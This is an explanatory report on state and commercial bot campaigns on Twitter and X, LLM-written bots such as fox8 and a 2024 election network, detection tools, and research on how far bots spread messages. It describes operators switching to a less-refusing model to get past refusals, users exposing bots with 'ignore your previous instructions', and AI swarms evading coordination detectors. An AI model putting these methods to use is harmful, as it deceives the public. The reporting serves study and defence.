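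Twitter published two counts that are easy to confuse, one of accounts it connected to the IRA and one of automated accounts it linked to Russia. The 3,841 IRA accounts posted 175,993 tweets in the period Twitter investigated, of which about 14,800 (8.4 per cent) concerned the election. The second count found 50,258 automated accounts that had tweeted about the election, 13 times as many accounts but only 0.016 per cent of all accounts on Twitter. Twitter did not link this larger group to the IRA or the Russian government, so it could include private spammers and ordinary Russians who automated their accounts.

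In October 2018 Twitter released nearly ten million tweets from 3,836 IRA accounts. *Twitterbots*, an analysis of these tweets by the security company Symantec, identified 123 "main" accounts, each with at least 10,000 followers, that mostly published new material. The other 3,713 were "auxiliary" accounts, which mostly reposted. The IRA often created these in batches. In May 2014, for instance, it set up 514 of them and seven fake news outlets.

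The fake outlets had names such as "New Orleans Online" and "El Paso Top News". Symantec found that 96 per cent of them were fully automated, using services that checked blogs for new posts and tweeted each one. One of these services, Twitterfeed, announced in 2016 that it would close. By August all but one of the outlets had stopped tweeting, and by December they had resumed using a different service. Symantec suspects that technical problems during the switch caused the interruption. Such problems would not have stopped staff who typed the tweets themselves.

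Symantec thinks a person ran the most retweeted account, TEN_GOP, which posed as a group of Tennessee Republicans. It tweeted 10,794 times and received just over six million retweets, or about 556 per tweet. TodayNYCity, one of the automated outlets, posted 58,630 tweets in English. It isn't among the 20 most retweeted English-language accounts, the last of which had about 104,000 retweets, so it must have received fewer than two per tweet.

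The IRA's own amplifiers contributed little to this success directly. Only 1,850 of TEN_GOP's retweets came from other accounts in the archive. Bots outside the archive, including those in the blacked-out section of Mueller's report, could have supplied some of the rest, but nobody has shown that they did.

Symantec says most of the IRA accounts were primarily automated, with occasional manual posts to make them look authentic. It gives no figure for the auxiliary accounts and doesn't explain how it recognised automation in them. This matters because people can also repost in bulk, and the IRA's staffed accounts reposted a great deal.

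In *Troll Factories*, the Clemson University researchers Warren and Linvill sorted the IRA accounts into five types: right trolls, left trolls, news feeds, hashtag gamers (who joined in Twitter word games) and fearmongers. In *Engaging with others* (2020), they followed the right and left trolls from 2015 to 2017. New trolls began by replying to prominent users in the community they wanted to join. Over an account's first 1,000 tweets, such replies fell from about 15 per cent of its output to less than 5 per cent. The trolls then spent months gaining followers while posting roughly equal amounts of original material and reposts from outsiders.

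In September and October 2016 the troll accounts changed again, and more than 90 per cent of their posts became reposts of accounts outside the operation. By May 2017 they had reposted more than 100,000 different accounts, mostly small ones that already shared the politics the troll was pretending to have. Accounts with invented American personalities had therefore taken over amplification themselves. Their faster and steadier output after 6 October is consistent with a switch to software, but the study did not measure how they posted. A bot-detection tool might well have flagged them whether or not they were automated.

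Twitter told about 1.4 million people in the United States that they had interacted with accounts potentially connected to the IRA. It said it would not notify everyone who had seen the posts. The figure shows that the campaign reached real people, but not whether it changed their views.

### The Russian bot farm of 2024

In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 X accounts and seized two internet domains used to register them. According to its affidavits, a deputy editor-in-chief at the Russian state broadcaster RT led the development of software for creating and running false accounts. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members, who included RT employees, had access to the software.

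State-sponsored Russian media used software called Meliorator to create three kinds of account, according to American, Canadian and Dutch agencies in the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024). The first kind had a photograph, a biography and political opinions, and did most of the posting. The second had almost empty profiles and liked existing posts. The third, which was the most convincing, drew on data collected from the web, built up followers, and repeated and amplified false claims by other accounts.

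The IRA had divided its work in a similar way, but Meliorator also automated the personas. An operator chose a type of person, and the software filled in details such as location and ideology, then used the account to like, share and comment. This is the clearest evidence of automation in these cases, because the agencies examined the program itself rather than inferring automation from posting patterns.

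The evidence on reach is much weaker, because neither the announcement nor the advisory gives the accounts' follower counts or the number of people who saw their posts. The Justice Department's examples, from October and November 2023, include an account posing as a Minneapolis resident that posted a video of President Putin talking about Poland. X had suspended a significant number of the accounts before the government acted.

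### Chinese networks and the pandemic

The network that Twitter attributed to China in June 2020 had 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 amplifiers. Twitter wrote that the amplifiers existed to engage with the core accounts and to inflate their view counts.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of June 2020 Twitter takedowns linked to China, Russia and Turkey* (2020) examined the core accounts of the China-linked network, which posted about the Hong Kong protests, Taiwan, the exiled billionaire Guo Wengui and COVID-19. Posts about the virus increased in late January 2020 and peaked in late March. These posts mainly praised China's response, sometimes by comparing it with that of the United States or Taiwan. Most of the network's tweets were in Chinese, and China blocks Twitter on the mainland, so the likely audience was Chinese speakers elsewhere.

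Most core accounts had fewer than ten followers and no biography. Their operators had created them in batches on the same day, with similar names. That suggests mass production, but people could still have written the posts. The amplifiers are more likely to have been automated, since they mostly reposted the core accounts. According to *Sockpuppets Spin COVID Yarns* (2020), the Observatory's longer paper, Twitter left the amplifiers out of the public data, so outsiders could not test this.

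Other Chinese accounts spread a false story about the origin of the virus. In a complaint cited by Reuters, the US Justice Department accuses Chinese intelligence operatives of using fake accounts to blame Fort Detrick, an American army research facility. China's foreign ministry did not comment on the complaint.

### What 200,000 accounts amounted to

On 27 August 2026, X said it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them had posted about AI data centres in the United States, claiming that the centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the grid. Many Americans share these worries.

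X called the accounts "suspected Chinese" but gave no details about their operators, their connection to China or their reach, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. X also did not say what the other 199,800 accounts had been doing. TechRadar wrote in its headline that the network posted "to thousands of followers", but gave no evidence for this in the article.

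*X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* (Stan, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill, one of the two Clemson researchers who had studied the IRA, looked for the posts. He searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag from the screenshots X had published, and found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement, and Linvill thinks X probably suspended them before they could attract followers.

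Linvill's statement to Business Insider that "no real humans" had seen the posts is slightly too strong, because people often read a post without liking or reposting it. The search also covered only one hashtag, and 59 accounts are fewer than a third of the 200. Still, neither X nor anyone else has produced evidence that the posts had a real audience. X's announcement, by comparison, had 3.2 million views by 1 September.

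The number of accounts in a network is a poor measure of its reach because creating accounts is much easier than attracting followers. A network can grow from 2,000 accounts to 200,000 without gaining any readers. People or bots outside the IRA archive reposted a single account, TEN_GOP, nearly six million times.

The attribution is weak too. In June 2026 OpenAI reported a similar effort by users who wrote to ChatGPT in simplified Chinese and hid their location. This is good evidence that the users were Chinese, but it doesn't establish that they worked for the government. X has published even less about its own case.

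### The American campaign against Chinese vaccines

In spring 2020 the US military began a secret campaign against China's influence in the Philippines. Reuters uncovered it four years later. Soldiers and contractors in Tampa used fake accounts to pose as Filipinos and attack Chinese masks, test kits and eventually the Sinovac vaccine, the first to become available in the Philippines. One typical tweet read, in Tagalog, "COVID came from China and the VACCINE also came from China". At least six senior State Department officials objected, but a secret order from 2019 allowed commanders to go ahead without their approval.

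Reuters found at least 300 Twitter accounts that matched former military officials' descriptions of the operation. Almost all were created in summer 2020 and used the slogan #Chinaangvirus ("China is the virus"). The 150 or so accounts that the company had traced to Central Command were part of a parallel effort to tell Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. The White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, though some continued for a while.

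It isn't clear how much of this was automated. When Reuters asked about the 300 accounts, X removed them and said they belonged to a coordinated bot campaign. It based this on activity patterns and internal data that it didn't publish. Reuters describes an operation with a large staff, and its sources mention soldiers and contractors, not software. Both descriptions could be right if staff wrote the messages and programs posted them, but X may have used "bot" to mean any fake account.

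The military's fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, but Reuters could not find out how many people saw the posts about vaccines. A scandal over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos suspicious of vaccination, so the country's low vaccination rate doesn't show that the campaign worked. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the 114 million people in the Philippines were fully vaccinated, and President Duterte was threatening to jail those who refused.

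### Governments that target their own public

The largest domestic campaign in Twitter's June 2020 announcement was Turkish. Twitter linked 7,340 accounts to the youth wing of the AKP, President Erdoğan's party. The accounts had promoted the 2017 referendum that increased the president's powers, accused an opposition party of terrorism and built support for the war in Syria. The Stanford Internet Observatory found batches of fake personas with similar usernames, and "retweet rings" whose members retweeted one another.

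The network also used hacked accounts, some of which belonged to organisations that criticised the government. Central control of the hacked accounts suggests that software ran them, though party volunteers could run a retweet ring by hand.

The Turkish network had tweeted about 36.9 million times, 106 times as much as the core of the Chinese network (348,608 tweets), with less than a third as many accounts. Some of the Turkish network's tweets were cryptocurrency spam, and others may have come from the rightful owners of hacked accounts, so the campaign itself was smaller than the total suggests.

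Twitter also removed 1,152 accounts linked to Current Policy, a Russian media operation that supported Putin's party and attacked the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Its main account had more than 150,000 followers. Another account posed as an independent polling company and asked leading questions. However, many of the network's most popular accounts belonged to a business that sold retweets. These accounts posted jokes or photographs, so their followers were not necessarily an audience for propaganda.

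### How the cases compare

| Campaign | Accounts | Use of automation | Evidence of reach | Basis of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRA | 3,836 in the 2018 archive | Automated news feeds and many reposters; leading persona apparently run by hand | Six million retweets for one account | Platform records and Mueller's investigation |
| Meliorator network | 968 | Software created and ran the personas | None published | Affidavits, shared domains and the program itself |
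| Chinese network, 2020 | 23,750, plus about 150,000 amplifiers | Likely among the amplifiers | Few followers, little engagement | Platform records, unpublished |
| X's announcement, 2026 | About 200,000 | X called it a bot farm | At least 59 accounts had no engagement | "Suspected" only |
| US military in the Philippines | At least 300 | Unclear | Views unknown | Insiders and an official's admission |
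| Turkey | 7,340 | Hacked accounts under central control | Not measured | Platform records, naming a party's youth wing |
| Current Policy | 1,152 | Coordinated cross-posting, possibly automated | Over 150,000 followers for one account | Platform records |

States use bots to post in volume, and some have tried to run entire campaigns with them. There is much less evidence that bots attract an audience. The two Chinese networks had by far the most accounts and showed the least sign of being noticed. The IRA had its greatest success with an account apparently written by a person, but its staff could also fail to attract others, and almost nobody outside the IRA used its trolls' vaccine hashtag.

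These cases probably exaggerate how much states depend on bots, because platforms can easily spot thousands of accounts registered on the same day but have much more trouble finding a patient employee with one believable identity. Symantec calculated that the average IRA account stayed active for 429 days, and that figure covers only the accounts Twitter eventually caught.

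## What changes when bots write with language models?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write new text for every post and reply, so a bot no longer has to repeat itself. This removes most of the signs of a bot from its writing, but not from the way operators run large groups of accounts. The networks of these bots that researchers have documented on Twitter and X posted more convincing text than older bots did, but attracted few followers.

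### Which clues disappear

Older bots mostly reposted other accounts or filled in templates. Some, for example, attached strings of conspiracy hashtags to pandemic news. Searching for a phrase from one of these tweets could turn up hundreds of near-copies. With a language model, the operator tells the model whom to pose as and what to promote. The software then passes it somebody's post, and the model writes a fitting reply. Two hundred accounts can make the same point in different words.

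Ferrara (2023), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, lists the signs that early researchers looked for: very frequent posting, a recently created account, an account that follows far more accounts than follow it back, repetitive text and tightly connected groups. A language model directly removes only the repetitive text. It also corrects clumsy grammar and lets a bot hold a conversation, which software could not do convincingly in 2017.

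The other signs depend on how the operator runs the accounts. Accounts may still post at inhuman speed, share a server, link to the same websites or attack the same candidate. An operator can vary the timing, but a campaign needs its accounts to promote some of the same things. Bots that use language models also sometimes reveal themselves by posting the model's refusal to write what the operator wanted, or part of the instructions given to the model.

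### The fox8 botnet

ChatGPT refusals posted by mistake exposed the first large botnet known to use ChatGPT. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023. The phrase alone was a poor test for bots, because 76 of the 100 accounts they inspected seemed to belong to people sharing or discussing ChatGPT's answers.

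Some of the remaining accounts kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets. All three sites were created on the same two days in February 2023, copied articles from well-known media and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to them and named the group after one of the sites, fox8.

The researchers chose the accounts because of the links they posted, so those links can't count as separate evidence that the accounts belonged together, but the accounts' connections can. On average, each account followed about 13 others in the group, and this number varied much less than it does among ordinary users. Two fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group of users interested in AI.

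Viewed individually, the accounts looked ordinary. Most were more than seven years old, and on average they had 74 followers and had posted about 150 tweets. They mixed original tweets (26 per cent), replies (36 per cent) and reposts (38 per cent), and some posted stolen selfies. They mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

Yang and Menczer found 1,205 tweets whose text revealed that ChatGPT had written them, roughly 1 per cent of what the accounts had posted. In 81 per cent of these, ChatGPT was refusing to write something harmful or negative. Another 12 per cent came from requests it couldn't carry out, such as browsing Twitter. Harmless requests rarely produce a refusal, so these figures don't show that the operator mostly asked for abuse. The operator could have hidden most of these tweets with a simple filter for the telltale phrase, so more careful operators may have escaped notice.

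### Political replies in the 2024 US election

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a political network of at least 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times since January 2024, always in reply to real users. The accounts posed as American conservatives and took sides in seven races, supporting Donald Trump for president. They also replied to posts about sport, probably to look like ordinary fans.

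The network first used a model from OpenAI. In June it switched to Dolphin, a model designed to refuse less. Dolphin's tweets also showed signs that a language model had written them, because some included notes. One note said that the tweet did not mention Israel, "as specified in the instructions". Others referred to saving kittens, which led Linvill and Warren to instructions that Dolphin's creator had published, telling the model that a kitten will die each time it refuses.

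By mid-September the network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one repost for every 50 posts. TEN_GOP, the Internet Research Agency's most successful account, had averaged 556 retweets per tweet. The Clemson accounts had about 24 followers each, most of them apparently fake.

The bots did not need followers to be seen, however, because anyone who opened the original post might see their replies below it. A typical reply had several dozen views. At 30 views each, 130,000 replies would have had about four million views, though one person can account for many of them. Linvill and Warren compare the replies to campaign signs in front gardens, which make a candidate look popular without arguing for anything. The network supported the losing candidate in two Republican primaries, but those results don't show whether it won either candidate any votes.

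Linvill and Warren thought the operation was too large and skilled to be the work of a lone enthusiast. They also thought that focusing on minor races and issues was unlike a foreign state. They considered a domestic campaign possible, if not likely, but could not identify the operator.

Clemson's researchers and the security company Alethea were also the first to detect a later American network, most of whose accounts were created in September and October 2024. According to The Insider, a quarter of its posts appeared at more than 200 words a minute, and the accounts always waited at least ten seconds between posts. A person can paste prepared text that fast but would be unlikely to keep it up across a whole network, so the speed suggests software, though not necessarily a language model. The Insider reports that the network received 4.7 million views.

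### Can detectors and people recognise these accounts?

Botometer rated almost all the fox8 accounts as human, with recall close to zero at a threshold of 2.5 out of 5. Yang and Menczer both helped develop Botometer, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance. They point out that its training data predates ChatGPT.

They then tried two programs that look for machine-written text. GPTZero scored all the tweets near zero, even those whose text identified the writer as an AI. A detector from OpenAI did better, giving high scores to the self-revealing tweets. Averaging its scores over each account's tweets separated the fox8 bots from an equal number of people fairly well, with an F1 of 0.84.

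That result did not hold for ordinary accounts. Yang and Menczer applied the same threshold to 1,986 accounts from a random sample of tweets in May 2023, and it labelled 815 of them (41 per cent) as bots. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many were people with one or two very short tweets, since the detector gave high scores to "thank you" and "amen". Half of the accounts in the first test were bots, but bots of this kind were probably rare on Twitter, so false positives far outnumbered correctly identified bots.

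Detectors built since then may not solve the problem. In the 2025 version of their paper, Cresci and colleagues warn that many new detectors are still trained at least partly on obsolete data, and that the accounts in a dataset are usually some years older than the dataset. A detector can therefore do well in its developers' tests without having been trained or tested on a bot that uses a language model. Collecting newer examples has also become harder. Yang and Menczer wrote in 2023 that the end of free API access might make it impossible to repeat their study or find similar botnets.

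Methods that compare accounts are more promising, because they don't depend on the writing. The fox8 accounts shared websites, hashtags and followers, which would have exposed them even without the slips. But a method tuned to those similarities might miss a botnet that shares something else.

People also have trouble recognizing these bots. Yang and Menczer write that even experts could not easily identify a fox8 account by looking at that account alone. In 2024 some users on X tested suspected bots by telling them to ignore their previous instructions and do something else. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Toby Muresianu got an account posing as a disillusioned Democratic voter to write a poem this way. A poem is good evidence of a language model, although a person could write one as a joke. An account that doesn't reply could still be a bot, since the accounts in the Clemson network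 never answered people who replied to them.

### X's measures against chatbot replies

By 2026 the most visible bots of this kind were nonpolitical. In February, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) complained about AI bots that replied to tweets with banal comments, often followed by a question to keep the conversation going. He had just learned that companies sold software for this as "reply guy tools".

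In October 2025, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the company had removed 1.7 million bots that posted reply spam, according to Social Media Today. In February 2026, Bier warned that accounts would probably face suspension "if a human is not tapping on the screen". On 23 February, X also restricted replies through its API. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), a program could now reply to a post only if the post's author had mentioned or quoted the program's account. This blocks unsolicited replies through the API, but not replies from programs that imitate a person's clicks on the website.

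The restriction did not end the problem. In July Bier announced the removal of 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies, and said that AI engagement "without a human in the loop" went against X's mission, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). That removal was small compared with the rate Bier had given in April, when he said that X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute. At that rate, X would suspend 42,000 accounts in less than three and a half hours.

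Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collected the updates Bier then posted on the effort over a day. Most of the accounts had posted commentary about artificial intelligence to gain followers, so that AI companies would pay them for promotion. One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months as X blocked each method. Others had used Grok, X's own chatbot, until X blocked that too. Bier said X now responded within 12 to 18 hours.

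Bier also claimed that 99.99 per cent of spam on X had an economic motive. That figure is too precise to take literally, because X can't know every operator's purpose. A month later, X also announced the suspected Chinese network that had posted about data centres. But fox8, which promoted cryptocurrency, fits his broader point that spam is mostly commercial. The removals also caught at least one person by mistake, who regained access about 12 hours after asking for a review, though one complaint doesn't show how often this happens.

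X still allows some chatbots. In August 2026, it opened an API for businesses that want a chatbot to answer customers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*). This fits X's rule that software may reply to people who ask for a reply.

### Could groups of AI agents fake a consensus?

So far these bots have used language models mainly to write. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about groups of AI agents, programs that use language models to plan and act as well as write. They define a malicious swarm as a group of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work on several platforms.

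Their argument starts from the idea that people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and give more weight to people who seem independent. Suppose a senator's post gets 20 replies from people, 14 critical and six favourable. If ten agents each add a favourable reply in a different style, a reader will see 16 favourable replies and 14 critical ones. An operator with thousands of agents could do this in many communities at once and keep whatever wording worked best.

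The argument depends on several assumptions. The first is that software can cheaply produce varied, believable text, and fox8 and the Clemson network are good evidence for that. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) also cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

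As of October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues had found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms of AI agents conducting influence operations at scale. The necessary parts exist, though, including agents that plan and simulations in which many agents interact. The researchers expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy, local knowledge and credibility while software supplies volume, translation and consistent personas.

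The agents would also have to avoid detection. Methods for detecting coordination look for accounts that behave too much alike, so agents might evade them by posting at different times and in different styles. They would still have to push the same message, which detectors could look for. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose that platforms continuously monitor for unusual coordination and allow public audits, but they acknowledge that swarms could learn to imitate a real grassroots movement. A detector strict enough to catch such swarms might also flag real campaigners.

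Finally, a false majority can influence people only if they see it and it changes their minds. Whether it changes minds is a question for experiments on opinion. The main objection to the argument is that campaigns already have enough text but get too little attention. Linvill told Axios for *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) that AI posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues themselves note that 1 per cent of Twitter users received 70 per cent of the exposure to the Internet Research Agency's posts in 2016. They attribute the agency's limits partly to the cost and slow pace of human work, which AI could overcome.

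More text alone would not have broadened that audience. AI could help more with gaining followers, which is slow work. The agency's staff spent months building believable characters, and software that did this equally well could run thousands of them at once. Fox8 and the Clemson network had few followers, averaging 74 and 24 per account. Accounts with few followers can still reach people by replying to other users' posts, but the platform decides which replies to show first.

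Swarms could also do harm without persuading anyone. Kevin Leyton-Brown, one of the 22 researchers, expects people to become less trusting of unknown voices on social media, according to the University of British Columbia's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026). That would make fake accounts less effective, but also favour celebrities and make it harder for unknown people with a real cause to be heard.

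## Do bots spread messages further than people do?

In most studies that compare bots with people, the accounts that spread messages furthest on Twitter belonged to prominent people and news organisations. Bots posted more than their share of links to unreliable websites and may have helped some of those links get noticed. But the studies don't show how many more people saw the links as a result.

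### How researchers measure spread

A repost cascade is an original tweet and all its reposts, including those by people who found it through someone else's repost. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, use four measures of a cascade. Size is the number of accounts involved, and depth is the number of steps from the original tweet to the most distant repost. Breadth is the largest number of accounts at any one step. Structural virality is low when everyone reposts from one popular account, and high when the message passes from person to person in long chains.

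None of these measures shows how many people read a message. Researchers often add up followers instead, which gives the number of potential exposures. X shows view counts, but bots can inflate them. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators did this before the US midterms for AI-made clips of celebrities attacking Democrats.

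Other measures describe accounts rather than messages. An account is central if many others repost it. PageRank, first used to rank web pages, gives more weight to attention from important accounts. Researchers can also delete the suspected bots from the data and see how much of the spread remains.

Suppose 101 bots follow one another and nobody else follows them. One posts a rumour and the other 100 repost it. An actor with 80,000 followers finds the tweet in a search and reposts it. Then 40 of the actor's followers, who have 200 followers each, repost it too.

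| Stage | Accounts in the cascade | Depth | Bots' share of reposts | Human followers who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bots repost | 101 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| The actor reposts | 102 | 1 | 99% | 80,000 |
| 40 of the actor's followers repost | 142 | 2 | 71% | Up to 88,000 |

The bots made 71 per cent of the reposts, but no human follower saw the rumour through them. The bots were responsible for the whole audience if the actor shared the rumour because 100 reposts made it look popular, but they added nothing if the actor would have shared it anyway. The cascade looks the same in both cases, so repost data alone can't show which is true.

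### Early posts and famous targets

The main evidence that bots help unreliable stories spread comes from Indiana University, where Botometer was built. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017) analysed 13.6 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 low-credibility sources between May 2016 and March 2017. In a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared at least one of these articles, Botometer, with a threshold of 0.5, labelled 54 (6 per cent) as bots. Those 54 had posted 31 per cent of the sample's tweets linking to such articles. Of the 961 most active accounts in the whole collection, Botometer labelled 33 per cent as bots.

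The 31 per cent figure is based on only 54 supposed bots. They averaged about 66 tweets each, compared with nine for the other accounts, so the figure could change considerably if a few of them were actually very active people.

Shao and colleagues also examined who shared the 1,000 most popular stories during their first hour on Twitter. Bots were especially common in the first few seconds. The researchers suspect that this early sharing exposed many people to the stories and made the stories more likely to go viral. However, they looked only at stories that went viral. Bots may have been just as quick to post thousands of articles that nobody else shared. Some of the first accounts could also have been the websites' own automatic feeds, which would post first anyway.

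The accounts with the highest bot scores tended to mention people with many followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false story about illegal votes. These mentions show whom the bots tried to reach, but not whether those people noticed or shared the tweets.

There is better evidence that ordinary users passed on what bots posted. People did most of the reposting, and they reposted low-credibility links from bots as readily as those from other people. Articles with more bot tweets also had disproportionately more human ones. An article with ten bot tweets might have 50 human tweets, while one with 20 bot tweets might have 150. Shao and colleagues take this to mean that bots amplified the articles. But a more exciting article would attract more people anyway, while bots might post every article at about the same rate.

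To find out how much the spread depended on bots, the team built a network of 630,368 accounts and the reposts between them, then removed accounts one at a time. Reposts fell fastest when the team started with the accounts that others had reposted most, which were unlikely to be bots. Removing accounts in order of bot score was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles in circulation. It also cut total reposts substantially, but only after the team had removed more than a tenth of the accounts (about 63,000). The test suggests that a much smaller number of prominent people mattered more than bots, although Shao and colleagues conclude that bots were critical to the network. The test also assumes that nobody else would have posted the same links if the bots had not.

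### Bots on the edge of the network

In the Catalan referendum study, Stella and colleagues argued that bots increased people's exposure to inflammatory posts even though the bots were not prominent. People were on average 1.8 times as central in the network as bots, as measured by PageRank. But the accounts that bots reposted and mentioned most tended to be the ones that people reposted and mentioned most, with a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation disappeared when the researchers rearranged the connections at random, and they concluded that bots strategically targeted influential people.

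The random test rules out coincidence, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that bots and people reposted the same popular accounts. A bot that reposts an influential person's tweet doesn't influence that person, and it shows the tweet only to its own followers unless the repost also helps the tweet rise in Twitter's rankings.

How often people engaged with the bots is more informative. Human supporters of independence reposted, answered or mentioned bots almost 100 times as often as opponents did, so bots may have had a real audience among them. Overall, though, the review *A new sociology of humans and machines* reports that only 3 per cent of interactions went from people to bots, while 76 per cent were between people.

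Bots elsewhere also concentrated on politicians. *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter* (2019) describes groups of Italian bots that reposted the same few people, the largest of which supported right-wing accounts. Forelle, Howard and colleagues found in *Political Bots and the Manipulation of Public Opinion in Venezuela* (2015) that less than 10 per cent of reposts of Venezuelan politicians came from platforms associated with bots, and they called the effect subtle.

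### False news with the bots removed

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral collected about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017 in which people spread stories that fact-checkers later investigated. False stories spread faster and to more people than true ones. The top 1 per cent of false cascades involved between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely involved more than 1,000. These figures count only the people who took part in a cascade, so many more people probably read the stories.

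Vosoughi and colleagues made these comparisons after removing every account that a detection tool labelled as a bot. When they put the bots back, true and false news both spread faster by about the same amount, and false news kept its advantage. The advantage also remained when they used a second tool, changed the detection threshold, or deleted all cascades that bots had started, including people's reposts. They concluded that false news spreads further because people are more likely to share it.

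This is good evidence about the difference between true and false news, but it doesn't support the broader claim that bots don't matter, though people often cite it for that. Suppose that without bots a false story gets 600 reposts and a true one gets 100. If bots double both numbers, the false story still gets six times as many, even though bots account for half of all reposts.

Deleting bots from the data also may not remove their indirect influence. In the invented cascade, deleting the bots' 100 reposts would leave the actor's repost in the data even if the bots had prompted it. Deleting every cascade that a bot started solves this problem for those cascades, but not for tweets that a person wrote and bots promoted. Shao and colleagues make a similar objection.

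They also point out that fact-checkers investigate only a small, unusual selection of stories. Vosoughi and colleagues had anticipated this and had students check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. The differences between true and false news were nearly the same.

### Verified accounts during protests

*Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) compares bots with established accounts in tweets about the Catalan referendum and France's Yellow Vests, a protest movement for economic justice that began in late 2018. The researchers' classifier labelled about four in ten accounts as bots. They separated out the few that Twitter had verified, under 1 per cent of all accounts, which belonged mainly to news organisations, journalists and public figures.

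These verified accounts received far more reposts than unverified bots or people, even after the researchers allowed for differences in follower numbers and activity. Unverified bots were only slightly more central than people. But there were so few verified accounts that together they received only a small fraction of all reposts. Bots as a group produced more content and interacted with more people than the verified accounts did.

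The result also depends on what counts as a bot. The classifier had flagged the verified accounts in this group for bot-like behaviour too, so under the broad definition some of the most central accounts may have been bots, such as newspapers' automatic feeds. In this study, anonymous automated accounts were less successful than well-known accounts that were automated or posted very regularly.

González-Bailón and De Domenico also tested whether bots made some news outlets more prominent on Twitter than their web audiences would suggest. Outlets that did better on Twitter than on the web were reposted by more bots, but also by more people. The relationship disappeared when the researchers measured bots as a share of each outlet's reposters. They did not study other ways of gaining attention, such as flooding a hashtag or manipulating Twitter's rankings, and they warn that bots may be more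 successful there.

### Supersharers

A small group of people can post most of the links to false news without any bots. Nir Grinberg and colleagues reported this pattern among American voters on Twitter in the 2016 election and suggested that the heaviest sharers, or supersharers, were cyborgs. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) tested this in the 2020 election with a panel of 664,391 registered voters. In that panel, 2,107 people, or 0.3 per cent, posted 80 per cent of the links to fake news sites, which pose as news outlets but lack editorial standards.

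About 5.2 per cent of the panel followed at least one of these supersharers, who supplied nearly a quarter of the fake news that their average follower could have seen. For 11.3 per cent of their followers, they were the only source of it. The supersharers were older on average than other users, with a mean age of 58, and were more likely to be women and Republicans.

Most of the supersharers seem to have posted by hand. Using Botometer and manual checks, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimated that at most 7.1 per cent were bots, with a margin of error from 2 to 12 per cent. Supersharers posted at much the same times of day as other users and were no more likely to use apps that support automation. They stood out for reposting, which made up three-quarters of their tweets, compared with a third for the average panel member. They averaged about 16 links to political news a day, including roughly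 three to fake news sites, a volume one person can easily manage.

The study can't show how much bots contributed to fake news on Twitter as a whole, because Baribi-Bartov and colleagues built the panel by matching voter records to accounts by name and location. This would have excluded nearly all bots with invented identities, which probably explains much of the gap between their 7.1 per cent and the 33 per cent that Shao and colleagues reported for the most active accounts on Twitter. The two studies also covered different years and used different methods of checking.

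*Characterizing YouTube and BitChute Content and Mobilizers During U.S. Election Fraud Discussions* (2022), which was not limited to matched voters, examined accounts that shared video links in Twitter discussions about supposed fraud in the 2020 election. It classified only 2.8 per cent of them as bots, and even fewer, 0.26 per cent, were verified accounts. These are shares of accounts, so they don't show whose links reached the most people.

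### How far the results conflict

Most of these findings are compatible. Bots can post many links to an article in the first seconds after it appears, while people produce most of its later reposts. Bots can also speed up the spread of all kinds of news without giving false stories an advantage. And a few thousand people can send their followers large amounts of fake news whether or not bots do the same elsewhere.

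A large combined following doesn't show that bots spread messages further than people do, either. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* found that a small number of bots posted a disproportionate share of the tweets and had many followers between them. But QAnon bots had less estimated impact per account than the other bots, probably because so many of their followers already agreed with them. Adding up followers also counts a person ten times if they follow ten bots.

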